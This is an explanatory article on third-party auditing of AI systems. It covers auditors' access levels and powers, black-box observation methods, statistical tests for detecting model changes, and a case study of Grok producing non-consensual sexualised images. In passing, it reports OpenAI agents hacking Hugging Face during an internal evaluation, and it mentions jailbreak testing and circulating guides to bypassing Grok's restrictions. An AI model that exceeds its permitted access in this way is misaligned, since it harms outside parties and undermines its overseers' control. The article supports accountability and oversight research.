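# Access levels for third-party AI auditors, from observation to intervention

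## What an outside auditor can see and what it may do

In a third-party AI audit, a person or body independent of both the developer and its customers examines an AI system and reports the findings. Accountants, aircraft certifiers and food inspectors do comparable work in older industries, but the practice is new in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Developers who grant deeper access usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

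An auditor's position depends on two things that are easily confused: how much of the system it can see and what it may do about what it sees. Its powers can range from writing a web post to taking the system off the market. An auditor can have extensive access and no power to act, or the reverse.

### The path of one request

Suppose a pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website, and a customer asks it whether she can take two painkillers together. The company that built the underlying language model is the developer. The pharmacy, which put that model into a product, is the deployer. One company can be both, as when OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own models.

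Her question (the prompt) goes first to the pharmacy's software, which typically adds standing instructions (the system prompt) and sometimes documents from a database. An input filter checks the text and accepts or rejects it. If the text passes, the model generates a reply in small units called tokens. An output filter checks the reply, often while the model is still generating it, and releases or stops it. The customer sees whatever the filter releases. The rest of the world can see the exchange only if she then posts a screenshot.

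It is common to filter both the prompt and the reply. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a cloud service that runs both through classifiers for every model it sells directly, except audio models. *Exstill* (2026), a technical report on chips for small models, reviews what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published about their own screening and finds that the systems are converging on the same design. Some checks run alongside the reply, so the user may have read the text before they finish.

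The filters need not belong to whoever built the model. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, puts the rules for admitting a request and releasing a reply in settings that the deployer controls, and the deployer can swap in a different model without changing them. So the live system, the version serving real users, combines a model, instructions and filters, and several companies may control different parts.

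An outsider could stand at various points along this path:

- On the customer's own device, a browser extension that she installs can read both sides of the conversation and hide part of a reply.
- On the pharmacy's servers, an outsider with the right permission could read the logs, the system prompt and the filters' verdicts, or run a filter of its own.
- Inside the developer's systems, it could read the model's activations (the numbers a model computes on the way from prompt to reply) and halt a reply midway.
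- At the far end it can look at the screenshot, but by then there is nothing left to stop.

Limited access also restricts what an outsider can conclude from a finding. The screenshot shows the combined effect of the instructions, the model and the filters. If the chatbot declined to answer, the refusal may have come from the model or from a filter, and the outsider often can't tell which from the screenshot alone. If the output filter blocked a dangerous answer, there is no public trace of it.

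### Who is watching

Developers usually monitor their own AI systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes automated monitoring for misaligned behavior in all external use where the model operates tools. A parallel system inside the company pages staff, who can stop a workload. Continuous monitoring of this kind can give the monitor both detailed access to the system and the power to intervene, but it isn't independent because the company is checking its own product.

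A second kind of auditor is a contractor that the pharmacy hires to test the chatbot before launch. The contractor reports to the pharmacy and sees what the pharmacy is able to show it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls this a second-party audit, one that a contractual counterparty carries out or pays for.

The independent auditor answers to neither company. Papers differ in how they label auditors. In 2018 Facebook engaged a non-profit, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess the human-rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. Raji and colleagues give this as an example of a third-party audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would call the non-profit an "external" auditor because Facebook hired it, and reserves "third-party" for auditors the company did not hire. *AI auditing* (2024) would call it an "internal" auditor, a label it applies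 to any auditor that has a contract with the audited company.

The label is therefore not very informative, and it is more useful to ask who controls the audit. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists the decisions over which a developer has to give up some control: who does the work and for what pay, which questions and methods are in scope, what access the auditor gets, and what happens to the results. A contract for access does not by itself end an auditor's independence, but it nearly does if it lets the developer suppress the findings.

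### How much an auditor can see

Depth of access runs from public outputs, through the auditor's own queries and then internal records, to the model's internals.

Public outputs are replies that someone else obtained and chose to share. They can prove that a failure happened, but they are poor evidence of how often failures happen, because people rarely post ordinary replies. An auditor that sends its own queries can repeat a question, change one detail at a time and count the failures. This access is enough for some purposes. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), guidance from a US government agency, notes that input and output data may suffice to examine whether an application has produced unlawfully discriminatory outcomes.

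Internal records include logs, system prompts, test results and staff recollections. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating how the agents had behaved and why. The resulting report from the independent evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), opens with a statement about what OpenAI had redacted. Model internals, the last level of access, are the weights (the numbers set during training) and the activations.

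Access is usually described as black-box (inputs and outputs only), grey-box (some internal information) or white-box (the full model). The meaning of "grey-box" varies between papers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for someone who has the logs and system prompts but not the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for partial access to the model itself, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, and grades access to documents and background information separately.

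Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show why depth of access matters. A financial firm deploys another company's model as an advisory assistant, and over several weeks the assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm can match logs against prompts and replay the parts it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can check whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator sees only the harmful replies and has to infer the cause from them, with much lower confidence.

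In practice, access is more uneven than a scale suggests. An auditor may have the weights but no logs, or logs but no system prompt, and a serious investigation needs several kinds of access at once. The Decoder reported that after the Hugging Face incident, METR said investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar episodes.

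### What an auditor may do

An auditor's power to act starts with publishing its findings and leaving others to decide what to do about them. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed the section on automated AI research in an Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Flagging means taking a finding to someone who can change the system, who still decides whether to act on it. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government AI institutes that found safety issues, which developers addressed before release.

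An auditor with the power to block can decide on its own to keep an output from reaching the user. Modification goes further and changes the output, or the system behind it, so that the user receives something different. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a guard program placed between user and model. When a reply fails one of its checks, the guard can instruct the model to repair it, check the new version and deliver it. Users may not realize that a reply has been repaired, though they will often notice when one is blocked.

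Withdrawal takes the whole system out of service. Anderljung and colleagues mention that outside findings could inform a regulator's or the company's decision to recall a deployed model.

The table gives an example of each step. The arrangement into two scales is this reference's own.

| Scale | Step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Public outputs | Reading a chatbot reply that a user has posted |
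| | Own queries | Asking the same loan question many times, changing only the applicant's sex |
| | Internal records | Working on OpenAI's premises for six days, as METR's investigators did |
| | Model internals | Comparing a model's weights before and after an update |
| Power to act | Publishing | METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report |
| | Flagging | Government testers reporting faults to a developer before release |
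| | Blocking | A browser filter hiding a reply that contains a listed phrase |
| | Modification | The guard in *PLLuM* having a failed answer rewritten |
| | Withdrawal | A regulator ordering a chatbot off the market |

A higher step on the second scale does not always include the lower ones. For example, a regulator that can order a recall may be unable to edit a single reply. Interventions also differ in how many people they affect. A browser filter blocks text for one person, while a filter on the developer's servers blocks it for everyone.

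### Seeing a lot and doing nothing, and the reverse

An auditor with everything that Charnock and colleagues count as white-box access, including the activations and permission to retrain the model, still works on a separate copy. If the auditor discovers that the model gives dangerous advice about painkillers, a pharmacy chatbot that uses the model will keep giving that advice unless someone with control over the chatbot steps in.

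The browser filter, by contrast, needs only a list of phrases and a page of text. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a screening pipeline whose first stage matches patterns in the text of a prompt, takes less than a millisecond, and can block the prompt, allow it or pass it on for closer checking. That stage does not use the model it protects. The same method in a browser would hide a sentence regardless of which model or person wrote it.

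*PGuard* (2026) is a clearer example because the depth of access stays fixed while the power to act changes. Its detector reads the model's internal state as the reply forms. The application can be set to report a flagged passage, interrupt the reply or steer it in another direction.

In practice the scales affect each other. Some blocks depend on reading activations, and *Exstill* points out that an application built on another company's model has no activations to read. Anderljung and colleagues also observe that whoever decides on access holds a de facto veto over the scrutiny.

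### Test copies and live systems

Read access is permission to look at something, and write access is permission to change it. Sending a question to a public chatbot counts as reading because it doesn't change the answers other users get.

White-box access, as Charnock and colleagues define it, includes fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. "Full access" in this literature therefore includes changing the model, which a reader could easily mistake for power over the product. For these experiments, evaluators need a test copy, a separate version whose changes never reach users. They might fine-tune it, or ask for a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual refusals, to find out what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. Write access to the live system, by contrast, lets whoever has it change what the pharmacy's next customer reads, by editing the system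 prompt or loosening the output filter.

Testing a separate copy of the model also gives an auditor better evidence about the model itself, while testing the live system gives better evidence about what users receive. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests (attempts to trick the model past its refusals) in its GPT-6 Astra document on the main model without its production safeguards, and the document states that the results measure only one layer of protection. Real users face more layers. Charnock and colleagues warn that the safeguards around a commercial product can hide the upper limit of what its model can do.

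A copy also becomes outdated. If the pharmacy rewrites its filter rules, its chatbot behaves differently even though the model has not changed. This supports Anderljung and colleagues' request that outside scrutinizers get access to every component of a deployed system.

### Whose consent

When an auditor works "with consent", its access depends on who consented. The developer can give access to the weights, the training data and its internal test results. The deployer can share its own logs, system prompt and filter settings, but not weights it never received. A user can share her own conversations and install what she likes in her own browser.

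A law can require a company to give outsiders access even if the company has not agreed to it. NTIA cites the European Union's Digital Services Act, which in some cases requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data.

Even careful documents blur the distinction between provider and deployer. NTIA's notes cite the same pages of a comment from Stanford researchers twice, once as recommending access subject to "provider consent" and once as recommending it subject to "deployer consent". For the pharmacy's chatbot, the provider and deployer would be different companies, and one might consent where the other refused.

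Agreeing to let an auditor look is also separate from agreeing to let it act. A pharmacy that opens its logs to an auditor has not agreed to let the auditor stop replies, and a customer who installs a filter has agreed to blocking only on her own screen.

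## Observing a deployed AI system without the developer's permission

Outside auditors can study a deployed AI system without the developer's consent. They can collect replies that are already public, ask their own questions through ordinary accounts, gather conversations that users donate, or repeat a test over time to find out whether the model has changed. Terms of service and privacy law may still restrict these methods.

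### Collecting public outputs

This method works best on a service that publishes its replies. xAI's chatbot, Grok, has its own account on X, a social network that xAI also owns. Users tag the account in a post and it answers in public. Most chatbots answer in private, so an auditor can observe only the replies that users choose to share.

The auditor first chooses where to collect posts and what period to cover. It then gathers posts without searching for harmful ones, because searching for a word like "bikini" would make posts involving bikinis seem more common than they are. It also needs the total number of posts in the period to estimate how many are harmful. A program sorts the collected posts, people check some of them by hand, and the auditor keeps copies in case the originals disappear.

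The total can come from a commercial supplier. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) got their total from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. But the platform can block research, as X did with the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch's research into sexual images on the network (Marsh, *Sexualized images on X*).

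### Asking through an ordinary account

An auditor can test how a service handles a particular request by signing up as a customer and making the request. A careful test starts with a written list of prompts and a rule for judging the replies. The auditor opens a new conversation for each prompt, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones, and repeats each prompt several times. It changes one detail at a time and records the date, the type of account and the country.

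On January 26, 2026, reporters ran a small test of this kind on Grok for CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026). They asked both the Grok tool that X offers to verified users and the free standalone app to put a colleague, who had agreed to the test, in a transparent bikini. They used a device in Britain, then made it appear to be in Belgium and in the United States. Grok complied, although X had announced restrictions twelve days earlier.

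Auditors can learn more by changing the facts they state in their prompts. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images when users told it that the subject had not consented. A misunderstanding about consent can't explain that result.

Tests like these prove that a failure is possible, but they can't show how often ordinary users encounter it, because the auditor chose the prompts. A company that recognizes the testers' accounts could also treat those accounts differently.

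### Conversations that users donate

An outside auditor can study private use through conversations that users donate. It recruits volunteers and explains what it will keep. Each volunteer exports an account history or installs a tool that records new conversations. The auditor removes names and other identifying details, ideally before the text leaves the volunteer's device, and then sorts the conversations much as it would public posts.

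For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected about a million ChatGPT conversations by offering free access through their own web page to people who agreed to let them record the conversations. They warned that these people were not representative of ChatGPT's users as a whole. The page was on a site popular with programmers, and its anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would not write under their own names.

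When people donate transcripts from their own accounts, the bias is probably in the opposite direction, because they can leave out whatever embarrasses them. Someone who used Grok to make a fake nude image of a classmate is unlikely to volunteer the transcript, and the classmate doesn't have it.

### Testing whether the model has changed

A company can change the model behind a service without telling anyone. It might compress the model to save money, train it further, or send some requests to a cheaper one. An auditor's earlier findings may then be wrong. Asking the same question again is not enough to tell whether the model has changed, because language models choose their words partly at random and the same model will often give two different answers. The auditor has to compare many earlier answers with many new ones.

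Gao, Liang and Guestrin worked out a way to do this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They looked at companies that sell access to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A test of this kind goes as follows:

1. The auditor runs the published weights on its own machines and collects several answers to each prompt on a list.
2. It sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the company's service.
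3. It scores how similar pairs of answers to the same prompt are, for example by counting the positions at which their text matches.
4. It adds the average similarity within the first group to the average similarity within the second, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If both groups come from the same distribution, the result should be near zero. Statisticians call this quantity the squared maximum mean discrepancy.
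5. It shuffles the answers into two random groups and repeats the calculation many times, to learn how large a result chance alone produces. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the published model.

With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% across the alterations the researchers tried, so it typically caught an altered model about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, they then applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from Meta's weights.

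Compression, a software bug or a hidden instruction could each produce a mismatch, so a mismatch doesn't mean that the service is worse or that anyone cheated. A pass is also weak evidence that the model is unaltered, because the test often misses real alterations. A closed model has no published weights to compare with, so the auditor has to use answers it collected earlier from the model as the reference. It can then learn that something changed between two dates, but not what changed.

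Later work made the test harder to evade and cheaper to run. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based on text alone do poorly at detecting a provider that swaps the model for only some requests. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, asked the service each question only once, so the traffic looked less like a test. They ranked each answer among many from a trusted copy of the model. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.

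*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), by Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, reduces the cost by requesting a single token and tracking the probabilities the service reports for it. This detected one step of further training at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Many services don't report those probabilities. A 2026 successor, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoids the need for them by finding prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. A slight change to the model then changes which token is more likely, and the difference appears in the output text.

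### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

The best-known recent use of public outputs concerns Grok's image editing. In August 2025, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content. Through December, more and more X users replied to other people's photos with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the results publicly. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31 through January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

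AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, gathered its data on January 2. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes two collections covering December 25 to January 1: 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account and 20,000 images that Grok had made. Neither collection was exhaustive or filtered by content. The group's later policy brief calls all 50,000 posts image requests, but the original analysis put the share that asked for an image at a quarter or more.

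Bouchaud had a Google model, Gemini, describe each image. It found people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, in 53% of them, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud went through that group by hand and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young. A hand check of 100 images from the whole set agreed with Gemini's overall figures, although a sample that small can be off by about ten percentage points.

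AI Forensics repeated the measurement two weeks later. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire was below 10% by January 13 and 14.

In between, on January 2, Paris prosecutors added Grok's deepfakes to an existing investigation of X after two French lawmakers complained, according to itmania.hu's Hungarian-language report *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. Sources disagree by a day or two on some later events. For the national blocks and X's second round of restrictions, the table uses the dates in Kapoor (2026), *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. AI Forensics' timeline places them on January 12 and January 15, respectively.

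| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2 | Paris prosecutors add Grok to their investigation of X | itmania.hu |
| January 5 | AI Forensics publishes its report | AI Forensics |
| January 7 | Wired and AI Forensics report more explicit material on Grok's own site | AI Forensics |
| January 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of the year | AI Forensics |
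| January 8 | X limits Grok's image creation to paying users (January 9 in AI Forensics' timeline) | Conger and colleagues |
| January 10 | Indonesia blocks Grok | Kapoor |
| January 11 | Malaysia blocks Grok | Kapoor |
| January 12 | Ofcom, the British media regulator, opens an investigation of X | AI Forensics |
| January 13–14 | The share of images with people in minimal attire is below 10% | AI Forensics |
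| January 14 | California's attorney general announces an investigation | Kapoor |
| January 14 | X says Grok's account will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing | Kapoor |

The two blocks cut off all uses of the chatbot, including harmless ones. NPR's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) described them as temporary, and Malaysia's was to last until Grok had effective safeguards.

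### Why the share fell

Most of the problem had gone nine days after AI Forensics published its report on January 5, but the two measurements in the table, taken a fortnight apart, aren't enough to separate the report's effect from other causes. The report probably did add to the pressure on X, since Kapoor cited its figures in covering X's announcement. But French prosecutors had acted three days before the report appeared, and by January 13 X was also dealing with two national blocks, a British investigation and an order from Brussels.

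The users had also changed. AI Forensics found that verified accounts made 22% of the images before X limited image creation to paying users, and virtually all of them afterwards. The users in the second measurement may therefore have been asking for different things. NPR reviewed Grok's public images and found that Grok had stopped producing scantily clad women several days into January, though it sometimes still produced men in bikinis. That suggests the system changed as well, but it doesn't show who ordered the change or why.

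After the January 14 announcement, Conger and colleagues saw Grok ignore most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A falling count of "minimal attire" could therefore partly reflect a switch from bikinis to these other garments.

### What continued on Grok's own site

X's restrictions applied to Grok on X, but people could still make sexual images in private on Grok's website and app. AI Forensics found that these were far more explicit than anything the public account had posted. In the 2,000 user conversations it examined, the overwhelming majority of the material contained nudity or sexual activity, including deepfakes of politicians and images of people who may have been minors. AI Forensics passed these to French regulators and to Point de Contact, an organization with official standing under EU law to report illegal content.

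The CBS test on January 26 showed that the problem had not fully ended on X either. The reporters succeeded with the tool for verified users, which is separate from the account that replies in public. An auditor who collected only that account's posts would have missed this.

In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's site, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly.

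### Where the investigations stand

The European Commission opened its formal case on January 26. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), covers the risks of building Grok into X. A spokesperson told CBS News that the case excluded the standalone app because the Digital Services Act applies only to designated platforms. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have covered it in its yearly risk reports. None of the three reports did. The Commission had still not decided the case when she wrote on December 3, the same week that a separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

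In Britain, Ofcom said on October 14 that it was now deciding whether X broke the law. Ofcom also narrowed the investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints, The News International reports, because X had fixed a fault that let users who had not verified their age see pornography.

The French case has become more serious. Police raided X's Paris offices in February. In May the prosecutor handed the matter to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, X and xAI under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk had called the original inquiry politically motivated. *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images* (Chan, 2026) reports that Ireland's data protection regulator, the lead privacy regulator for X in the EU, also opened an inquiry in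 February.

Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies on November 23, claiming that the companies disregarded safety in building and releasing Grok (OPB, *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers*, 2026). *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these were the first state lawsuits over Grok against SpaceX, which had by then taken over xAI.

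### Three million images, from a sample of 20,000

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualized images in eleven days. This was the most widely repeated figure. Conger and colleagues published it next to their own estimate, which was much lower.

| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
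| Period | December 25 – January 1 | January 1–7 | December 29 – January 8 |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of anyone, swimwear included |
| Share | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

CCDH drew 20,000 images at random and classified them with the help of AI. It found that 12,995 were sexualized and applied that share to a total of about 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

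For a random sample of this size, the 95% margin of error on a share of 65% is about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images. The gap between CCDH's total and the Times's is 1.2 million, about forty times that margin, so sampling error explains little of it. The two counted different things. CCDH included men and children, and it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Counting only the women in AI Forensics' figure gives 43% (81% of 53%), very close to the Times's 41%. None of the three could measure consent, and the lack of it is what made many of the images abusive.

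Estimates for smaller categories are less certain. CCDH identified 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle later wrote of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which presents the central estimate as a minimum and equates CCDH's category with the legal category of child sexual abuse images.

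### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose instead that an auditor draws 20,000 outputs at random and finds nothing harmful. The true rate could still be above zero. If a fraction p of all outputs is harmful, one random output is clean with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a completely clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

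(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 20,000 clean samples, the limit is 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. At that limit, a service that made 4.6 million images in eleven days could have made about 690 harmful ones. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor would need three million clean samples.

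This assumes that the auditor recognizes every harmful output it sees. If its classifier catches only half of them, the limit doubles.

The rule also assumes that every output had the same chance of entering the sample and that each draw was independent. If half of a chatbot's outputs are private and an auditor samples only the public half, 20,000 clean results limit the rate in that half to 1 in 6,700. The rate in the private half could be anything, so the limit for the whole service is a little over 50%. A larger public sample would hardly lower that limit.

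Repeated outputs from the same people cause a milder problem. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from about 8,500 users. If each user's images had been very similar, the sample would have been equivalent to only about 8,500 independent images, and a clean result would have been consistent with a true rate as high as 1 in 2,800.

Bias can also distort a positive percentage. AI Forensics' policy brief states that 83% of the people requesting images appeared male. Bouchaud's original report based this figure on profile pictures, only 30% of which showed a face. The proportion of men may be different among the other 70% of users.

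### Out of sight

Private conversations are the largest gap in what outside auditors can observe, and conversations donated by users fill only part of it. Use inside the developer's company is even harder to observe. For example, the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, which an auditor could not have reached through a customer account.

Outsiders also can't count the outputs a filter blocked, so an unsafe model behind a good filter can look safe until someone changes the filter. X is a partial exception because requests to Grok there are public too, so an observer can see which ones got no reply.

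Causes are mostly hidden as well. Grok generated an explanation for CBS News, which was that it treated pictures as fiction if it couldn't identify the people in them. But a chatbot's account of its own rules is just another output, and it may not match the instructions and filters in place. Even a national regulator had trouble finding out from the outside what Grok had done with nudification. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told members of parliament in October, "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Internal documents that reached the press may explain part of what happened. According to Vergnolle, they indicated that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

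## Whose permission observation needs

Observation from outside needs no help from the developer. Whether an auditor should go ahead over the developer's objection is another matter, and so is whether the law lets it. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The system's outputs affect the public.
2. Looking at a system does not change it.
3. A company that can refuse scrutiny will refuse it where scrutiny matters most.

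The argument for observing without permission has three premises: the public has a stake in what the auditor might find, the developer loses nothing when the auditor looks, and requiring permission would keep auditors away from the worst problems. Each premise is roughly true but has exceptions, which limit the methods the argument can justify.

### Effects on the public

The first premise is easy to defend for Grok's image editing, because the people in the photos had not asked Grok for anything. Private use can affect outsiders too. A fake nude image of a classmate can hurt her even if it appeared in only one chat.

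But having a stake in something doesn't give people a right to inspect it. Diners have a stake in the state of a restaurant's kitchen, but they can only review the meal. A health inspector can open the fridge because the law allows it. Similarly, the first premise supports examining what a chatbot gives to the people it serves, but an auditor that wants the logs or the weights needs a further argument.

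The premise is also weaker for some products. A tool that summarizes one law firm's meetings affects few outsiders, and the firm's clients probably care more about secrecy than about an independent audit.

### Looking without touching

Reading a public post doesn't affect the system, but sending a question uses the company's computers. The cost is trivial for a hundred questions, but an auditor aiming for the one-in-a-million limit needs about three million. The developer has little reason to object if the auditor pays the normal price, but an auditor that spreads the questions over thousands of free accounts is taking computing time without paying for it.

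Some tests can also cause the harm they are meant to detect. A tester who asks Grok to undress a real person gets the image if the safeguards fail, so it matters that CBS News' reporters used a consenting colleague. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that in some jurisdictions it can be a crime to knowingly get a model to generate certain content, even for a test. Products that act on the user's behalf raise a similar problem, because someone who tests a booking agent by reserving a table takes that table from another customer.

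So the second premise holds for reading and nearly holds for a modest number of paid questions, but it doesn't cover everything an auditor could do from an ordinary account.

### Refusing where it matters most

AlgorithmWatch's dealings with X fit the third premise well. In June 2025, about six months before the Grok scandal, the group asked X for public data to study "nudify" apps, and X refused. It also approached Apple's and Google's app stores. Marsh reports that both gave access fairly readily and that the most obvious nudify apps were hard to find there. Accounts advertising such apps were easy to find on X.

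That is weaker evidence than it looks, because X seems to have refused almost everyone. It sent the same refusal text to many other applicants, so it may not have been trying to hide this problem in particular. Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that X accepted just 4.7% of researchers' requests in May 2024 and told the European Commission that three part-time employees assessed them. Other companies have given outsiders access after embarrassing failures, as OpenAI did with METR after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

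The argument holds even if only some companies turn away the auditors they fear. When an admitted auditor publishes a favorable report, readers still can't tell whether the system is good or the company chose a friendly auditor. Observation that needs no permission gives them a way to check. It also helps honest companies, because readers have more reason to believe a favorable report that outsiders could have contradicted.

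Research on social media gives an idea of how much official access can leave out. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) used dummy accounts to record the posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then requested the same posts through the companies' official research channels. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the posts. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules, and some had already reached millions of views. The researchers could measure these gaps only because they had collected the posts themselves.

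### What the auditor agreed to

The developer can also object that anyone who opens an account accepts its terms of service. This objection is serious for tests run through an account, but much weaker for reading posts that anybody can see. People will disagree about how much accepting the terms should count. Users can't negotiate them, and the people harmed by an output may never have agreed to them.

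In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They found that the leading companies' terms prohibited much of the research that uncovers flaws, such as attempts to get past a model's safeguards. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over public-interest research, Midjourney most often. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and the researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

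The researchers withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the people involved, so readers can't check whether those suspensions were unfair. They openly describe one case, in which an artist showed that Midjourney reproduced copyrighted images. The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning, and the lost subscriptions cost him hundreds of dollars. Downloadable models such as Meta's Llama avoided this problem because researchers could test them on their own machines, without an account that could be suspended.

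Those findings are now dated, and companies often rewrite their terms. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use barred customers from automatically extracting output or bypassing safety measures, which would rule out many of the larger tests an auditor might want to run. An auditor should read the terms in force on the day of the test and keep a copy, since a dispute may depend on wording the company has since changed.

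### American computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal anti-hacking law in the United States, allows criminal charges and civil suits against people who access a computer without authorization or "exceed authorized access". For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms violated the Act. If it did, an auditor who gave a false name on a sign-up form might have committed a federal crime.

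Two court decisions made that reading much harder to defend. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics planned to test whether job sites discriminated by race or sex by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal court in Washington held that breaking a consumer website's terms does not by itself violate the Act's criminal provisions. It dismissed the case because the academics' plan was not a crime under this interpretation.

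*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant in Georgia who took money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in his favor. It held that a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to him, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. The court compared this test to asking whether a gate is up or down.

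An auditor that asks awkward questions through an account open to anyone is probably going through an open gate. The risk increases if the company bans the auditor and it returns under another name, or if it breaks into someone else's account. The Supreme Court did not decide whether a gate has to be a technical barrier or whether a contract can be one. Jailbreaks are harder to classify because they use a permitted account to get around a safeguard, and Longpre and colleagues note that the legal analysis is complicated.

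Companies can also still accuse researchers of hacking. Longpre and colleagues report that when OpenAI tried to get the New York Times's copyright suit dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its models amounted to hacking. A separate law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, lets companies sue people who circumvent technical locks on copyrighted works.

### Contract claims over scraping

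An auditor who complies with the anti-hacking law can still be sued for breach of contract. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the company hiQ had probably not broken that law by automatically collecting public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn then pursued its contract claim, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

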